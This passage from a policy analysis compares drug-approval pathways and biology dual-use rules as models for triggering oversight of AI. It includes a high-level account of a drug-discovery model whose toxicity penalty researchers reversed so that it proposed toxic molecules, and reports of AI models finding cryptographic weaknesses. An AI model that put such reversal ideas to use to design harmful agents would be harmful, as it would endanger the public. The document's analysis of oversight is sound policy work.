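An effect can reverse for some users. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, although other studies of similar tools found gains of 35% to 40%. Those tools are now old, and Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from one coding agent rose sharply when its developer released a better model. A negative result from one year may therefore be weak evidence about the next year's systems.

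### How often benefits reverse

Shrinkage is common in all this evidence, and reversal is much rarer. *How Often Does an Individual Trial Agree with Its Corresponding Meta-Analysis?* covers 647 meta-analyses, which combine the results of multiple trials. When the first trial found a significant effect, the combined result agreed with it about 84% of the time. Otherwise the combined result was inconclusive, and never significant in the opposite direction. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because a first trial tends to agree with an average that includes it, and some of the meta-analyses combined only two trials.

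The 19 very large effects that big trials failed to confirm are not known to be reversals either, because a treatment that does nothing or helps a little would give the same result as one that does slight harm.

The clearest reversals here, the heart drugs and the Bing bug, both involved surrogate measures. Luck alone seems to pose a serious risk of sign errors only when a study is very noisy and the true effect is small. So the first half of P1 is well supported, at least for dramatic effects and thin evidence. The second half is true, but nobody has a good estimate of how often large estimated benefits turn out to be harms, and the rate could be quite different for AI systems than for drugs.

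A regulator can better predict misjudgment from the spread, the plausible distance between an estimate and the truth, than from the expected benefit alone, because large benefits with strong evidence usually survive further testing. But a standard deviation calculated from trial data reflects only chance error. The doctors who prescribed encainide could have had a very precise estimate of its effect on heartbeats without knowing its effect on survival. A regulator would have to widen the spread whenever a developer's evidence measures a surrogate instead of the outcome that matters, and there is no formula for how much.

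### Is better measurement enough?

If large estimated benefits mostly just shrink, a critic can reasonably say that regulators need better statistics and have no reason to open a safety review. A diagnostic tool that saves 31 lives instead of 100 disappoints its buyers but doesn't hurt anyone. Some statisticians who criticised Bassler's study took a similar view of early stopping. Goodman and his co-authors recommended adjusting unusually large estimates downwards, and Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming called the exaggeration modest and easy to correct with existing methods.

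Bassler's team answered that accurate estimates matter most when other treatments exist or when the new one has important harms and costs. For example, the stroke system from the first section is estimated to save 1,000 people a year and kill 900. If the true benefit is only 20% smaller, the system saves 800 people and still kills 900, a net loss of 100 lives a year even though the estimate of the harm was correct.

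The same can happen when a new system replaces something that works. If the diagnostic tool saves 31 lives but the hospital drops a doctor's second reading, which used to save 50, the net result is 19 more deaths.

Shrinking an uncertain estimate also raises the estimated chance of harm. If the original estimates are taken at face value and the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, case B has about a 16% chance of costing lives and case A about a 2% chance. Adjusting for the record of earlier tools raises those chances to about 20% and 5%. These figures depend on that record, which is invented, but a regulator who accepts that a benefit is probably exaggerated may also have to accept a higher chance that the tool does harm.

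The critic is still right about some systems. If a tool has no serious harms, replaces nothing useful and comes with evidence about the outcome patients care about, then a smaller benefit means only that the tool helps less than expected, and a good trial or careful monitoring is enough scrutiny. For other systems, measuring the benefit properly may also serve as the safety review. The investigators in the arrhythmia trial counted deaths to find out how many lives the drugs would save, and that was how they discovered the harm.

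## Drug approval pathways for treatments that promise large benefits

American drug regulators have decades of experience with treatments that could save many lives but have only early evidence behind them. Every new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell it, but a large expected benefit changes how the FDA examines the drug. Senior staff get involved earlier, and the company can often get approval with less evidence but may have to provide more afterwards.

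### How a drug becomes a "breakthrough"

Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a drug qualifies if it treats such a condition and "preliminary clinical evidence" indicates that it may be substantially better than existing therapies on at least one clinically significant endpoint, which is an outcome that a trial measures, such as survival. A drug that extended patients' lives by a year would probably not qualify if an existing drug did the same.

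The company has to request the designation, which it can do as soon as it applies to test the drug in people, and the FDA must answer within 60 days. The evidence generally comes from phase 1 and phase 2 trials, which are early, mostly small studies that check a drug's safety and look for signs that it works. In its draft guidance, the FDA asked for enough patients to make the result credible but accepted that the data would not be definitive, according to R&D World. According to Citeline's *“Breakthrough” Designation*, the FDA explained in its final guidance that this evidence would probably be too weak to support approval and that a drug can lose the designation.

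A company with the designation gets meetings and prompt advice throughout development, a project lead who coordinates the FDA's specialists, and attention from senior managers and experienced reviewers. FDA staff also help make its trials efficient, for instance by limiting how many patients receive a treatment that may be worse. This is more scrutiny than most drugs get at that stage, but it is meant to bring the drug to patients sooner. Scrutiny and speed are fairly compatible here, because staff who advise on a trial's design can also make sure it will answer the questions they plan to ask later.

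The law still requires the company to provide substantial evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Congress nevertheless expected faster development to mean "fewer, smaller, or shorter clinical trials" in some cases. That is reasonable when the effect really is large. If a disease kills nearly everyone who has it and most patients on a new drug survive, a few dozen patients may be enough to show that the drug works. But the drugs with the most impressive early results probably also benefited most from luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

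### Other ways to move faster

The FDA has several other programmes for promising treatments, and companies often combine them.

| Route | What qualifies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough therapy | Early clinical evidence of a substantial improvement over existing therapies | Closer contact with senior staff, more efficient trials |
| Fast track | Potential to meet an unmet need in a serious condition | More help from the FDA, which can start reviewing an application before it is complete |
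| Priority review | An application for a drug that would be a significant improvement | The FDA aims to decide in about six months instead of ten |
| Accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate measure, or on an early outcome, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit | Approval comes before anyone has confirmed the benefit |
| Breakthrough devices | A more effective way to treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition, plus a further ground such as a significant advantage over existing devices | Closer contact, priority review, sometimes more data collection after approval |

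According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a drug needs early clinical evidence of a substantial improvement to qualify for breakthrough designation, but only the potential to meet a need to qualify for fast track. Brookings' *Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2015) adds that the programmes also differ in the kind of contact companies have with the FDA after designation.

It is hard to tell how much time the breakthrough designation saves, because the drugs that receive it looked unusually good from the start and might have moved quickly anyway. To account for this, *Breakthrough Therapies* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) compared them with similarly promising drugs from before the programme existed. The published version, *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026), found that the designation shortened clinical development by 23%. *FDA Breakthrough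 Therapy Designation* (Stern, 2024) used comparison drugs that FDA experts had picked and found a 30% reduction in the time from the meeting that follows phase 2 to approval.

Almost none of the time saved came from faster reviews of finished applications. Breakthrough drugs did get faster reviews, but Chandra and colleagues attribute these to other programmes. The breakthrough designation made the greatest difference to less experienced companies, which presumably had the most to learn from the FDA's advice. Early attention from a regulator can therefore save time, which supports P4, the premise that a check is usually worth its delay.

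### An AI system with breakthrough status

The breakthrough devices programme, which UCLA Anderson Review describes as partly modelled on the one for drugs, also covers AI. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system with breakthrough status that checks retinal photographs for eye damage from diabetes. It was the first such system that could give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, in which the system correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not.

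A promising AI system can go through close review and reach patients. But the study measured how well the system detected disease, not how many people kept their sight. Detection can save patients' sight only if they then see a specialist and get treatment.

The FDA's guidance on breakthrough devices allows somewhat more uncertainty about benefits and risks at approval if earlier access is valuable enough and the company will collect good data afterwards. Accelerated approval makes the same tradeoff for drugs, and researchers have studied it for much longer.

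### Olaratumab: a year of life that disappeared

In October 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to olaratumab, Eli Lilly's drug for soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. The drug also had breakthrough designation, fast track status and priority review. In a randomised trial of 133 patients, those given olaratumab with standard chemotherapy lived a median of 26.5 months, compared with 14.7 months for those given chemotherapy alone. A gain of nearly a year was unusually large for a disease whose treatment had hardly improved in decades.

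Lilly already had a larger trial under way, which randomised 509 patients. The results, reported in early 2019, showed median survival of 20.4 months on olaratumab and 19.7 months on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Lilly then withdrew the drug.

The first trial measured survival itself, so a misleading surrogate endpoint can't explain why the results differed. The most likely explanation is that the first trial was small and its result was due to chance, although the patients in the two trials also differed somewhat. If the extra year had been real, many patients would have lost it while waiting for the second trial. Instead, for more than two years, patients took a drug that did nothing for them. The FDA could not have known in 2016 whether the benefit was real, but it knew that the second trial, which had started before the approval, would provide an answer.

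### How many promised benefits hold up

The question of whether olaratumab worked was settled unusually quickly. In *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, which allowed at least five years of follow-up for each. Within five years, 43% showed a benefit for survival or quality of life, 41% did not, and results were still missing for 15%, according to The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years*. The true share with a benefit could be lower because the researchers relied on published data, according to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*.

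AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22% of the 46 uses, and 15% still had unfinished trials after a median of 6.3 years. The other 29 uses had regular approval, but trials had shown for only 20 that patients lived longer or better. The FDA often accepts a second surrogate measure as confirmation of the first. In a wider group of approvals, Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval relied on surrogate measures. A drug can therefore gain regular approval without anyone learning whether it helps patients live longer or feel better.

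Early access seems to have done a lot of good overall, which weakens the critics' case. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. It combined survival results from trials with estimates of how many people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, took each drug before its status was settled. About 179,000 people did, and early access gave them an estimated 76,000 extra years of life, an average of about five months each.

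The average conceals enormous differences:

| Effect of early access on each patient | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Gain of six months or more | 10 |
| Smaller gain | 35 |
| No gain | 41 |
| Loss | 4 |

Just three uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the life-years gained. If a regulator had held back all 90 drugs until their trials finished, patients would have avoided much useless treatment but lost most of those life-years. Early access cost Medicare $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value.

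The four losses out of 90, about 4%, roughly indicate how often a promising treatment turns out to shorten lives, which matters for the second half of P1. Some of the four may be due to chance, since Naci's team used the latest survival estimates even when they weren't statistically significant. But the team usually assumed no effect when a drug had no survival data, so the 41 uses with no gain may include more losses, as well as some real benefits.

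Final decisions also take longer for drugs that do not improve survival, so patients tend to spend longest on the drugs that help them least. Breast cancer uses that did not improve survival took an average of 36.4 months to reach regular approval or withdrawal, compared with 16.3 months for those that did. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* shows a similar pattern across 102 confirmatory trials linked to approvals from 1992 to 2022. Drugs whose trials found a survival benefit reached full approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Large effects are easier to detect, which explains some of the gap, but companies also have little reason to hurry a trial that might end a drug's sales.

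### Safety problems that appear after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a serious new safety event (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 FDA safety communications.

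Most of the main trials behind these approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Suppose a drug kills one patient in 5,000. If 1,000 people take it in a trial, there is only about an 18% chance that it will kill any of them. If a million people take it after approval, it will kill about 200. A longer review of the same trial data would not reveal this risk.

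Drugs with accelerated approval had more safety events than others. So did drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, perhaps because reviewers were rushing or because the evidence was hard to judge. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*. So speed alone does not seem to be the problem, although the quickest reviews may have been of the easiest drugs.

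A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, of which 69% also had breakthrough designation. The FDA later took safety action on 69% of them, a median of 2.2 years after approval. This figure is not directly comparable to Downing's 32%, because most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on a label, which Downing did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had a boxed warning, a safety communication or a safety-related withdrawal. Two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

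Breakthrough designation itself has a better record. Chandra and colleagues found no effect of the designation on drugs' later safety. This is reassuring about side effects, but it doesn't show that the drugs work.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992. Nearly half of the uses it approved this way from then until 2020 never got a completed confirmatory trial, according to research that Naci and colleagues cite. Congress tried to fix this in December 2022.

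The FDA must now set the terms of any confirmatory study by the day it approves the drug. These can include how many patients the company will enrol, the study plan and a target completion date. The FDA can also require the study to be under way before approval, as Lilly's was. If it doesn't require a study, it must publish its reasons.

Congress also changed how the FDA withdraws a drug. Instead of an informal hearing, companies now get notice, an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA can withdraw a drug if the company fails to pursue its study diligently, if the study doesn't confirm the benefit, if other evidence counts against the drug, or if the company's advertising is misleading.

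The law still leaves the FDA with a lot of discretion. The agency may require confirmatory studies to start early and may withdraw a drug after a failed study, but it doesn't have to do either. It can also continue to accept surrogates as confirmation. Decisions seemed to be getting faster even before the law changed. According to AACR, the time to withdrawal for drugs that lacked a clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years for those approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. It is too early to credit the 2022 law with any lasting improvement.

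### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme under which it would aim to review a chosen drug in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering a breakthrough, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States or strengthening supply chains, and making drugs more affordable.

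The US health department (HHS), which includes the FDA, announced the first nine voucher recipients in October 2025 (*FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors*). By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The approved drugs included a gene therapy for inherited deafness and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

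Officially, the evidence standard was the same as for other drugs. Review teams made their own recommendations and discussed them with a council of senior officials, but the part of the agency that usually makes the final decision still did so, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Still, a month or two is very little time to question a company's data. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS's *DIA* reports.

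Critics also suspected that, in choosing drugs, the FDA favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices. Two of the five priorities, domestic production and affordability, don't depend on how well a drug works. A regulator that reviews important products faster will face pressure over which products count as important.

The programme's status is now unclear. Commissioner Marty Makary, who launched it, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on November 12 that the agency had shelved it, which HHS denies. McGovern adds that career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the nine drugs still in the programme. If Reuters is right, companies can still apply, but their applications do not advance.

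The FDA (2026) may add another fast route to approval. In October 2026 it launched an initiative to design a separate framework for rare diseases, based on the evidence researchers can realistically gather from small groups of patients. It has published a white paper and scheduled a public meeting for October 28. Officials promise to keep standards rigorous, which is difficult when a disease has too few patients for a large trial.

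### What a regulator of AI could copy

Patients in a drug trial take the same substance, at the same dose, that doctors will later prescribe. An AI system's nearest equivalent to a dose is how much people rely on it, and this can vary between two hospitals with identical software. Doctors at one may check every answer from the new diagnostic tool with thin evidence (case B), while doctors at the other check hardly any. A trial at the first hospital would then be a poor guide to what happens at the second.

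Medicine also has a long tradition of trials, with established ways to choose a comparison group, measure outcomes and monitor patients. Few fields that use AI have anything similar. A school that buys an AI tutor may have no agreed measure of whether pupils learned more, and may not have thought to leave some classes without it. But AI tools can be cheaper to test than drugs usually are. A hospital group could turn on a diagnostic tool at half of its sites, chosen at random, and compare deaths within months.

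The biggest difference between drugs and most AI systems is that drugs need approval before they can be sold. A company agrees to a confirmatory trial because the FDA could otherwise refuse to approve its drug, and it has reason to finish the trial because the FDA could withdraw approval. Most AI developers need nobody's permission to launch, so an offer of faster approval gives them no incentive. If lawmakers copied the FDA's speed without its power to refuse, they would reduce scrutiny of promising systems and get no evidence in return. Medical device regulators already have that power, and government agencies have something close to it over the AI they buy.

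When a regulator must approve a product, breakthrough designation solves a problem that troubled environmental review, where agencies had a reason to play down large benefits. Drug companies volunteer their largest claims because they get help and a faster process in return. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so the FDA asks for clinical evidence before granting the designation. A regulator could offer the same terms to the developer of the diagnostic tool. The developer would provide early results from real patients, and the regulator would give the tool close attention and a quick decision. A larger study would already be running on launch day.

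The study would need a firm end date and would have to measure the outcome that matters, since the FDA's record is weakest on these two points. It would also have to account for changes in the software. Olaratumab was the same drug in 2019 as in 2016, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in three years. The 2022 law partly addresses this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer describe its planned changes in advance. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and if the change is large enough, the old study may no longer apply to the system patients are getting.

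## Research whose benefits and dangers come from the same ability

Drug regulators mostly look for harm to the people who take a drug. P2, the premise that large benefits and large harms often have the same source, concerns a different risk. A discovery or an AI model may work as intended, and someone may then use the same ability to hurt people. If that happens often, a large promised benefit is a warning sign even when there is excellent evidence that the benefit is real.

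### A drug-discovery model with its penalty reversed

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest AI example. A small American company had a model that proposed molecules for new medicines. The model rewarded predicted useful effects and penalised predicted toxicity, so its suggestions were less likely to poison patients. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical weapons, the company's researchers tried reversing the penalty so that the model looked for toxic molecules.

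In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not synthesize any of them.

The company couldn't have removed the dangerous part of this ability and kept the useful part, because a model has to predict toxicity to steer chemists away from it. The researchers admitted that they had worked on such software for years without thinking about misuse. A harm-only trigger that relied on developers to describe the dangers of their own systems would have given reviewers nothing to examine until the invitation arrived.

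A trigger based on the size of an impact, good or bad, might have missed the model too. It was one company's tool for suggesting drug candidates, most of which would fail long before reaching a patient, so nobody would have forecast that it would save thousands of lives. The experiment is strong evidence that the same ability can produce both a benefit and a danger, but it gives no reason to think that the size of one can be estimated from the size of the other.

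The danger is also easy to overstate. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take skill and ingredients, some of which governments control. But a proposed medicine, unlike a poison, has to get through years of trials to show that it is safe and works, so the harmful use may have fewer steps left than the beneficial one.

### How American officials choose which biology to examine

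Biologists have long argued about research that is useful and dangerous for the same reason. In 2011 scientists announced they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Supporters hoped such work would show health officials what to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that someone would copy the virus. Bird flu researchers voluntarily paused their work until early 2013 while governments decided what to do.

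The US government first used two lists to decide which research of this kind needed oversight. Under a 2012 policy, federally funded research needed a dual-use review if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, if it was likely to produce one of seven kinds of result, such as a more transmissible agent, and if others could foreseeably misuse the results. Lists like these are easy to apply, but a scientist could do the same experiment without a review by using an agent that wasn't listed.

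In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department adopted a new framework. The framework covered pathogens that scientists had enhanced and that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, rather than a list of agents. The government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) criticised that definition, warning that so much emphasis on pathogens with both properties could lead officials to overlook other research that might produce a pandemic.

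The White House responded in May 2024 with a policy that combined the two systems. It required special reviews for more studies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but was narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had disliked. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the final policy an A minus, and that scientists who worried about impeding useful research were also largely optimistic.

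Institutions prepared to start following the 2024 policy on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The deadline passed with no new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still funding risky work on viruses.

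The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived in July 2026. It drops lists of agents in favour of what it calls a risk-based approach. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as helping an agent spread or resist treatment, and if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund such research. If a project might meet the definition, an independent board reviews it first to make sure that it doesn't.

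| Policy | What triggers review | Where benefit enters |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | A listed agent, a listed kind of result and foreseeable misuse | Officials weigh it against the risks when deciding how to manage the project |
| 2017 framework | An enhanced pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | It must justify the risks; vaccine development and surveillance are exempt |
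| 2024 policy | More agents and kinds of result, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Researchers and reviewers weigh it after identifying the project |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes and possible serious harm to society | Researchers and reviewers weigh it against the risks; it can also speed up a review |

As of early December 2026, much of the new system has not been put into practice. Funding agencies were supposed to issue guidance to universities and other research institutions by mid-November, but none appears to have done so. Institutions have until mid-January to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until the agencies have finished their guidance and the new reviews are running.

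### Benefit as an excuse, a justification and a reason to hurry

None of these policies requires review of a project because it might do a lot of good. The 2017 framework even exempted projects with some beneficial purposes from review. When officials did review a project, they had to decide whether its benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method would work equally well.

The 2026 policy is less clear about how benefits count. A footnote to its definition of dangerous research advises weighing possible contributions to "medical countermeasures", such as vaccines and treatments, against the harm to society. Because the footnote is part of the definition, a large enough medical benefit could apparently move a project out of the banned category. The benefit would then be netted against the harm before the independent board had tested whether the benefit was real. An official summary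 from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, suggests the same reading when it describes the banned research as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits".

Potential benefits can also shorten a review. The board normally has 90 days, but agency heads can ask for a decision within 30 if these benefits exceed the risks and the research is either critical to national security or necessary for responding to a declared emergency. As with the FDA's fastest programmes, officials therefore have the least time to confirm a benefit in the cases where doing so is most important.

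Officials had a good practical reason to leave benefit out of the trigger. Almost every application for medical research funding promises better health, so a trigger based on promised benefit would send nearly all of them to the board. A trigger based on dangerous results spares most biologists from review.

The number of suspended projects gives a rough idea of how often P2 holds in biology. Officials suspended 40 in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site. NIH alone supports tens of thousands of grants, so this is well under 1%. Officials probably missed some dangerous projects, but even if they missed nine out of ten, the great majority of research that might save lives would not involve this kind of danger, so "often" is too strong a word for biomedical research as a whole.

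Several of the 40 may not have belonged there either. Some of the suspended work concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some concerned antibodies. When Trump signed the order, experts warned that its vague wording could stop studies with low risk and high potential benefit, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, similarly argues that the new policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch thinks agencies could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

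One part of the policy comes close to applying regardless of whether an effect is good or bad. Every lead researcher who applies for federal life-science funding must decide whether the project meets the definition and confirm the answer in writing. So someone considers misuse even when a project looks purely beneficial, and most projects require only a form. The independent board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, which matters because researchers have an obvious interest in answering "no".

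The policy is much more relaxed about AI. It doesn't ban purely computational research, even if someone uses a model to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. A proposal to make the agent would still fall under the policy. The White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, but, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes, it has not called for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. This is a reasonable place to draw the line if the laboratory work is the hard part. It would be a poor one if the design were the only thing that a skilled group lacked. (The drug company's experiment would have escaped on another ground, since most chemical weapons are not biological agents.)

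### AI and the cryptography that protects the internet

In 2026 AI companies ran into the same problem in mathematics. Cryptography keeps bank transfers and private messages secret by using mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. Researchers test it by trying to break it. If they find a weakness, defenders can replace the faulty method, but attackers can exploit the weakness until it is replaced.

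Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made the first results public in July. Researchers using one of the company's models had found two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this, because engineers were already replacing older methods and choosing new ones. His one reservation was that AI might undermine all of cryptography's hard problems at once.

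Later discoveries were more worrying. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

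On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, have restricted access to the findings, and are keeping their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks. They announced no pause. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

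Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had argued the day before that governments should not slow this research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust cryptography because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, a rival may find the weakness first and tell no one. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

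Whether she is right about a pause depends largely on how long rivals would need to find the weaknesses themselves and how long defenders need to replace the old methods. Nobody knows either figure, but suppose replacement takes three years. If rivals are six months behind, a pause mainly deprives defenders of their warning. If rivals are ten years behind but could steal the work tomorrow, a pause looks much better, at least until the companies have improved their security.

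Her distinction also shows that a benefit and a danger with the same source can sometimes be separated. Most organisations can protect themselves by knowing only which methods to stop using, while an attacker needs to know how the attack works. By publishing the warning and withholding the details of the attack, the companies can pass on much of the benefit and less of the danger, although outside cryptographers then can't check the findings or build on them. The drug company could not have divided its model this way, because the model relies on the toxicity predictions every time it proposes a molecule.

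Goldwasser objects only to slower research. She welcomes closer coordination between the companies, the security agencies and cryptographers, which is a form of scrutiny. A rule that triggers oversight for any large impact, good or bad, requires only that coordination.

### When a large benefit signals a large danger

In cryptography, the benefit and danger of finding a flaw tend to grow together. A flaw in a method that protects a billion people's messages is more valuable both to fix and to exploit than a flaw in one that protects a thousand people's. But the two don't always match. No working system depended on HAWK, so nobody could use the attack on it to steal anything, and finding the flaw early was nearly all benefit.

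In biology, two projects can have the same expected benefit but very different expected harms. Suppose researchers expect a new vaccine to save 10,000 lives, and expect an experiment that enhances a pathogen to save 10,000 as well, by showing health officials which wild strains to prepare for. Suppose the experiment also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Its expected harm is 0.001 × 10 million = 10,000 deaths, while the vaccine might cause ten. An oversight trigger based only on expected benefit would treat the projects the same. A trigger based only on harm would correctly pick out the experiment, because biologists have already described how it could go wrong. Adding benefits and harms together would also rank the experiment higher, at 20,000 lives against 10,010, but only after someone had estimated the harm.

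The vaccine is safer largely because it does one job, and even someone who stole it could only use it to protect people. The experiment produces knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which people can apply elsewhere. Expected benefit is therefore a better sign of danger when it comes from a general ability that people can direct at new targets, such as skill in mathematics or in predicting how a molecule will affect the body.

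Many large benefits come from abilities that don't also help people cause harm. Case D, the scheduling tool, saves about one life a year. If ten thousand hospitals adopted it, it might save ten thousand lives a year. Its failures could then matter a great deal, but it still wouldn't give anyone a new way to attack people.

Case A, the well-tested triage tool, is less clear. An attacker could reverse its ranking, as the drug researchers reversed their penalty, so that the most urgent patients waited longest and some might die. But the attacker would have to break into each hospital's system, and could hurt only the patients there. Someone with a copy of the toxicity model could use it against people with no connection to the company. A regulator estimating how bad misuse could be should ask whether it could harm people the system doesn't serve.

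Timing is also a problem. The benefits of an AI system mostly come after release, when people use it, but the danger can begin as soon as the ability exists, because an employee could misuse the system or a spy could steal it. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with models that had no customers yet. Oversight triggered by the expected effects of a deployment would have started too late for those models, whether the trigger counted benefits or harms.

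### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

An alternative is to name the dangerous abilities in advance, test each model for them, and apply extra scrutiny or safeguards to any model that has one. Developers already do this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities first, though it still planned to release the model widely (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) want developers of biological models to focus on abilities that could lead to very large outbreaks, and to test for them before release.

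For misuse, this approach has clear advantages over a trigger based on benefit. It would not cover the vaccine or the scheduling tool, but it could cover the drug company's model, whose expected benefit was modest. It applies before release, and it measures what a model can do more directly than training compute does. A regulator also doesn't have to trust the developer's forecast of how much good the system will do.

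The main weakness of a list of dangerous abilities is that someone has to think of each ability first, and the drug researchers hadn't thought of theirs. Biology policy suggests that this is hard to fix by rewriting the list. The 2012 policy covered 15 agents and the 2017 framework covered a narrow class of pathogens, so both could miss dangerous work. The 2026 policy covers every biological agent, and scientists now complain that it will stop work on a treatable disease. A long, vague list of dangerous AI abilities would probably cause the same complaints, because it would have to include abilities as broad as "advanced mathematics".

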